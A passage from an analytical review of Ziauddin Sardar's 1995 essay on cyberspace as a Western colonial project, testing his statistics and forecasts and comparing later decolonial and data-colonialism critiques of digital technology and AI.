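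The users Sundaram describes are neither Sardar's Western man nor his Bedouin. As movements of the oppressed castes gained political power, parts of the old English-speaking, upper-caste elite withdrew from public life into guarded suburbs and onto the Web. They browsed Western sites almost exclusively, which partly supports Sardar's argument. Hindu nationalists among Indians living abroad built sites that presented India as purely Hindu. Sundaram compares the result to a virtual museum, which is very close to what Sardar feared, except that Indians created it. The site of the Bharatiya Janata Party, the main Hindu nationalist party, was run from the United States.

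Sundaram was more hopeful about activists and about small bulletin boards, where people had begun to talk about politics and sex. In the 1980s India's social movements had been totally hostile to the computer, which they saw as the successor to the large dams that had driven people from their homes. By 1996 many activists accepted electronic networks while still fighting the dams. Sundaram thought they were drawn to a technology that offered experiment and pleasure without visible destruction. But he warned that one person's feeling of bodily freedom might mean displacement for someone else. His account of Indian users considerably weakens Sardar's claim that non-Western people would enter cyberspace only as exhibits.

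### The essay's figures

Sardar wrote that women made up less than 1 per cent of people online, and that most of these were bored housewives. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology were running a regular survey of Web users at the time. Georgia Tech's *General Demographics Bulleted List* reports on the survey of October 1995, a month after the essay came out, and puts women at 29.3 per cent. The share was 32.5 per cent in the United States and 10.5 per cent in Europe. Even the first survey in the series, in which women were scarcest, had found five times Sardar's maximum:

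| Georgia Tech survey | Women among respondents |
|---|---|
| First | 5.1% |
| Second | 10% |
| Third (April 1995) | 15.5% |
| Fourth (October 1995) | 29.3% |

Georgia Tech drew these figures from volunteers, most of them American, so they call for caution, but the samples were large. Pitkow and Kehoe (1996) report in *Emerging Trends in the WWW User Population* that about 13,000 people responded in April 1995 and 23,300 in October, or nearly one in every thousand Web users each time. The October split between men and women also closely matched the results of random telephone surveys. Women in the October survey were more likely than men to have heard of it through a Usenet announcement, by 21.5 per cent to 13.3 per cent, which weakens the possible objection that Sardar was writing mainly about Usenet. The women's occupations also give little support to his picture of bored housewives, since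 37.1 per cent were in education and another 20.1 per cent in computing.

Sardar's figure contradicts the rest of his essay. He says that the largest group of Internet users, like the readership of *Playboy*, is young, well educated, well paid and 80 to 90 per cent male. The other 10 to 20 per cent of that group should be women, but Sardar describes the remaining 10 to 20 per cent as white men and casts them as his violent colonial misfits.

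Sardar was right that users were mostly male and well off. The average income in the October survey was about $63,000. But 60.3 per cent of respondents had been online for less than a year, so the population he described was already changing.

Sardar also repeats the popular legend that the Internet was built to survive a nuclear war. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, mainly so that researchers could share scarce computers. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation separately proposed a network that would survive an attack. The military origin on which Sardar bases his theory of the frontier is therefore real, but less sinister than he makes it.

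### The forecasts

Sardar correctly expected the Internet to become a vehicle for shopping within a few years. Amazon had started selling books online two months before the essay appeared. He was also broadly right about banks, newspapers, video shops and job centres. But people now use phones for much of what he expected a box in the living room to do, and the post office has survived and delivers much of what they buy.

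Sardar's predictions about money were less accurate. He wrote that within ten years it would be almost impossible to trace criminal revenues, and that corrupted currency would destroy the world's markets. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009 and initially looked like a late fulfilment of the first prediction, records every payment on a public ledger. In 2022 American investigators traced bitcoin stolen from the Bitfinex exchange and seized about $3.6 billion worth. Criminals still launder enormous sums, often through banks and shell companies, and the police miss most of it, but this has not destroyed the world's markets.

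Sardar expected chips like those used for lost pets to be implanted in criminals, then children, then everyone. American regulators cleared an implantable identity chip for people in 2004, but hardly anybody wanted one. The mobile phone made it largely unnecessary, since people willingly carry a device that can track them. Sardar also predicted that tiny machines would connect directly to the brain in less than a decade. He was right about the timing, as in 2004 surgeons implanted a sensor in the brain of a paralysed man, who learned to move a cursor by thinking about it. But the device was an array of electrodes rather than nanotechnology, and the patient was trying to recover an ability, whereas Sardar had predicted a "transhuman" who would choose the design of his own body.

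Sardar had read about a holographic video the size of a teacup and expected holograms of complete people within twenty years, by 2015. The closest thing by then was the image of the dead rapper Tupac Shakur shown at a California festival in 2012, which was a flat picture reflected off a transparent sheet. Sardar also predicted that people would design their own virtual mates within a decade. This forecast was more accurate, but it came true much later than he expected, with companion apps.

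Pfaffenberger's forecast has proved more accurate about who would be online than about which languages the web would use. The American share of Georgia Tech's respondents was already falling before he wrote, from 80.6 per cent in April 1995 to 76.2 per cent in October. About three-quarters of humanity is now online, including more than a billion people in China. This also weakens the Gunkels' argument, since most people are no longer shut out. Yet roughly half of all websites are still in English, far more than the share of the world's people who speak it. Nor has connectivity had the effect on authoritarian governments that Pfaffenberger said they feared. China's rulers put their population online and kept control of it by monitoring users and deleting what they wrote, as Sardar had said a system operator could.

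## Later critiques of digital technology and AI as Western projects

Since 1995 many writers have compared technology companies with colonial powers, and much of what they say resembles Sardar's essay. They could have found the same ideas in postcolonial theory without reading him, but at least one of them, Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, did read him.

### Decolonial computing

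Ali (2017), in *Decolonizing Information Narratives*, quoted the 1996 reprint at length and called it "somewhat polemical". He agreed that the West had found a new outlet for its colonial energies after its colonies became independent, but thought Sardar had focused on the wrong technologies. Sardar expected VR and digital archives to replace the physical world with a copy. By 2017, phones, sensors and radio tags were putting computers into the physical world, and companies were collecting data on what people did there. Ali explained the difference with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the empire it depicts. Sardar feared that the map would replace the territory, whereas Ali saw the distance between them disappearing.

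Ali most admired Sardar's account of the frontier as a myth that turns the past into a story of progress and so guides how people will control the new territory. He also found Sardar's claim that people were moving away from wisdom and back towards raw data "somewhat prescient", and connected it with corporate enthusiasm for Big Data. The claim fits Big Data better than it fit Web surfing, because companies openly advertised large datasets as a superior kind of knowledge.

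Ali's own project probably did not begin with Sardar's essay. He proposed a "decolonial computing" in 2014, and *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* (Ali, 2016) bases it on the work of the philosopher of race Charles Mills and of decolonial theorists such as Walter Mignolo and Ramón Grosfoguel, and does not cite Sardar. The 2017 discussion treats Sardar as a forerunner, but the three-page version that Ali published in the conference proceedings omits him.

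Even the phrase "darker side" is weak evidence of Sardar's influence. Mignolo published *The Darker Side of the Renaissance* in 1995, the same year as Sardar's essay, and made the expression common among decolonial writers. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Can Cooperatives Defeat Digital Coloniality?* uses their vocabulary when it describes coloniality as the "darker side" of modernity. Coloniality, a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, means the ranking of peoples and kinds of knowledge that outlasts colonial rule.

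Ali argued in 2016 that computing is colonial because it is modern and colonialism made the modern world. In *Prolegomenon to the Decolonization of Internet Governance*, Ali (2018) admitted that this argument was too broad, since it would make decolonial theory colonial as well. He still held that computing was colonial, but he now needed reasons specific to computing. Sardar needs such reasons too, because he infers the character of cyberspace just as quickly from the civilisation that built it.

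Unlike Sardar, Ali asks the people who make computers to consider who is designing a system and from where, and to build with and for people on the margins of the world economy, drawing on what those people know. He is not sure this would be enough. The title of a talk, *Decolonising Computing?*, ends in a question mark because Ali was ambivalent about whether anyone could decolonise computing at all.

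### Digital postcolonialism

Petar Jandrić and Ana Kuzmanić, in *Digital Postcolonialism*, come closer to Sardar's subject but do not cite him. They treat the move online as a migration, with founders such as Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg in place of Columbus. The obvious difficulty, which Castronova raised about online games, is that the new territory had no natives. Jandrić and Kuzmanić answer that the settlers found their "savages" in the old territory, among the people who stayed offline.

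They take the mechanism from the Malaysian sociologist Syed Hussein Alatas, who studied how colonisers produced the "lazy native". The colonisers destroyed the local merchants' business, then declared the natives unfit for trade. Within a generation or two, the skills had died out and the description had become true. In the same way, once a society requires computers for work and education, it can call the people who manage without them backward and blame them for their own exclusion. Researchers who study how inventions spread already called such people "laggards".

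Sardar's theory of projection explains why the West would want to believe that others were inferior. Alatas's two steps improve on it by explaining how that belief can come to fit the facts, and a historian could check whether those steps happened. The Gunkels had not discussed the network's effect on people without access to it. Jandrić and Kuzmanić say that it devalued the skills those people already had. Their argument was easier to make when they wrote, since they report that only 34.3 per cent of the world was online at the end of 2013, from 92.9 per cent of people in the Netherlands to 1.1 per cent in Ethiopia.

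They also discuss the factories and raw materials on which the network depends, which Sardar ignores. They write that the global South does the "dirty work" of production, exports oil and minerals, and then pays for licences to use the software. They see their whole thesis summed up on the back of a smartphone, which is marked as designed in California and made in China.

Jandrić and Kuzmanić acknowledge the limits of the comparison. There is only one Mount Everest, whereas anyone can delete or duplicate a digital world, and they concede that expansion into digital territory is "clearly metaphoric". Sardar never concedes this. The concession does little to weaken their argument, because their evidence about factories and minerals concerns real places and does not depend on the metaphor.

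### Companies as empires

Sardar compared network carriers with the East India Company, and many others have since made similar comparisons. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium likens Meta, Uber and Airbnb to the chartered companies that served as tools of conquest. The most developed theory of this kind is data colonialism, the thesis that companies continue the colonial taking of land and resources when they take personal and cultural data.

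Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, explain how companies take people's data. Devices and platforms first arrange daily life so that it leaves a record. People come to accept this as normal, much as they accept working for wages. Companies then treat the record as something "just there", helped by the legal view that data has no owner. Finally, they combine the records and use them to sell things, rank people and manage workers. Couldry and Mejias reject the saying that data is the new oil because data, unlike oil, does not exist until somebody has organised people's lives to produce it.

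Ownerless data is legally convenient in the same way as Barlow's "unclaimed" real estate, and Sardar's criticism of the frontier would apply to it very well, though he did not make that connection. He expected others to collect "mountains of personal data", including medical and financial records, but he feared that hackers would make them available to anyone who asked. He saw data as a secret that somebody might steal, while Couldry and Mejias see it as a raw material. In their account, the ordinary user is the territory rather than the settler or shopper of Sardar's essay.

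They insist that they mean "colonialism" literally, and they define it by its long-term function, which was to take resources on a huge scale, make the taking seem normal, and so supply the growth of capitalism. Colonial profits helped to make industrial capitalism possible, and they expect data to do the same for whatever comes next. This definition makes their claim almost bound to succeed, because it leaves out conquest and foreign rule, which most people would consider essential to colonialism. The victims' losses also differ, since a person whose movements a company records can still walk about, while a farmer whose land a settler takes can no longer farm it.

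Couldry and Mejias would reply that people lose autonomy. A person under continuous observation is less free, and asking for consent does not help much, because companies can combine separate datasets and infer things that nobody agreed to reveal. They discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Julie Cohen to limit such combinations by law. Both the harm and the remedy are serious, but neither depends on an argument about empire.

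Ali, by contrast, complained in 2017 that an earlier version of the thesis, by the geographers Jim Thatcher, David O'Sullivan and Dillon Mahmoudi, had kept the word "colonialism" but dropped race, land and the experience of colonised people.

The geographers' paper, *Data Colonialism through Accumulation by Dispossession*, examined the capitalist motives behind data collection, and Ali thought this reduced colonialism to a matter of labour. His complaint about race also applies to some extent to Couldry and Mejias, whose account includes a London banker with a smartphone among the colonised.

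Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, meets part of this objection by reporting from particular places. Hao, an American journalist, argues that AI companies resemble empires because they claim resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, dominate research on their own technology, and justify all this as a mission to benefit humanity. She grants that they are not openly violent as the old empires were. In Kenya, workers for a contractor labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material from its users.

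That work bears directly on Sardar's subtitle. He had read the same kind of writing on Usenet and concluded that the West's darker side was now bouncing back on the West. In Hao's account, Kenyans read much of this material for low pay, on behalf of customers elsewhere. Sardar's essay does not mention data workers, or the electricity, water and minerals that computing consumes. Hao covers these at length, though she acknowledged that one of her most striking figures, for the water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use, was far too high because of a confusion of units.

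### Western values as the default

Sardar wrote that the makers of cyberspace had shaped it with "their subconscious perceptions and prejudices". *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, gives a less psychological account. Scientists, including those in computing, rely on evidence to decide whether a result is true, but also on moral and social values to decide which problems to study and how to apply the results. A system can therefore work as its designers intended and still carry one society's priorities into another.

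The Republic (2025) gives everyday examples. Early emoji had no range of skin colours, so one kind of person stood for everybody. During the pandemic, students with darker skin struggled to sit online exams because the monitoring software had trouble detecting their faces. Testing the software mainly on people who looked like its developers would be enough to cause this, without anyone projecting a repressed desire onto the students.

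Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they wrote their paper partly to advise fellow researchers to examine the assumptions in their technical work and learn from the communities their systems affect. This advice assumes that people inside the industry can change what they build, but Sardar's account of Western man gives little reason to expect this.

Language models have shown Western defaults in experiments. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food and a festival. Some received suggestions from a language model as they typed, and others did not. The model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Its suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', in style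 as well as content, and saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from international values surveys with the answers of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newer models to answer as someone from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

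These results support Sardar's suspicion that a technology can present one culture's habits as universal. They fit less well with his explanation that the technology expresses a civilisation's buried psyche, because a model learns mostly from text that millions of people wrote, much of it in English, and its default changes when the user adds a sentence. Most users will not add that sentence, however, and the Indian writers had not asked for American prose. OpenAI has since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of the effect may have changed.

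### Leaving the body

Sardar saw the hope of becoming "transhuman" as a symptom of loneliness and spiritual hunger. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace similar hopes through the AI industry. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements share people, money and a vision of enhanced or digital successors to humanity, and that this vision descends from eugenics. They say it leads wealthy backers to fund artificial general intelligence, a system with no defined purpose that engineers could test it against.

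Sardar's essay includes neither the history of eugenics nor the account of funding. The account of funding can be checked, but the argument based on descent from eugenics is weaker, because an idea with disreputable origins can still be sound and many people in the seven movements disagree with one another about digital minds.

Ali looks further back, to medieval Christianity. Following the historian David Noble, he argues that Europeans came to see technology as a way to recover the perfection Adam had before the Fall. He also traces the habit of dividing history into three ages from the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore to Toffler's three waves, on which the Magna Carta relied. This second link is not convincing, because three-part histories are easy to invent. Sardar's own sequence of colonialism, modernity and postmodernism would count as one.

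A 2011 dissertation by D. D. Mahendran, which Ali discusses, is a more useful addition. Mahendran argues that Western thought prized calculation detached from the body, and that computing and race both grew out of this ideal. The computer promised some people an escape from the body, while race reduced others to their bodies. Sardar describes the wish to escape as a weakness of Western man, whereas Mahendran asks who was in a position to have that wish.

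### China and public opinion

Much of AI is no longer Western, which is the strongest evidence against calling it a Western project. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and modify, are Chinese. Public opinion also does not follow Sardar's division between an eager West and its victims. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

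Ali quotes two other critics of the early Internet, the futurists Sohail Inayatullah and Ivana Milojević, who also conceded that they had not foreseen how quickly poorer regions would take up mobile phones, or how useful apps would be to disabled people and protest movements. But they maintained that large companies and dominant worldviews "still define the real".

Couldry and Mejias's 2019 article on data colonialism already lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies that profit from data, and Couldry and Mejias (2022) say explicitly that the concept covers China as well as Europe and North America. This makes data colonialism a thesis about large companies and the states behind them rather than about the West. That thesis is more plausible, but it does not support Sardar's claim about a single civilisation.

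Ali keeps the emphasis on the West by arguing that coloniality can lead people outside it to hold West-centric views too. That is surely true of some people, but if a Chinese model counts as Western whenever it resembles an American one, no model could be evidence against the theory, and Pfaffenberger's complaint about Sardar's method applies again.

A third answer concerns who controls the equipment. *Digital Colonialism*, a page of articles on the subject from the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, includes a 2025 argument that Big Tech offers open models but keeps the computing power and data, so developers in poorer countries end up doing its research for it. This is the best of the three answers because evidence could refute it. It would be wrong if those developers could run and adapt the models on machines they controlled and keep the profits. It also explains how people can be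 excited about AI and still get less from it than they give.

### Sardar on postnormal times

Sardar's later work discusses AI within a theory that centres less on the West. In *Welcome to Postnormal Times* (2010), he described an age between a dying order and one not yet born, marked by complexity, chaos and contradictions. *The Smog of Ignorance* (2020) discusses big data and AI as part of a change in how societies produce knowledge, in which ignorance becomes harder to recognise. Its subtitle, "Knowledge and Wisdom in Postnormal Times", names two things that Sardar said in 1995 were never really considered in cyberspace.

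He has not disowned the earlier essay. The copy on Sardar's website carries the date 9 May 2018 and no afterword.
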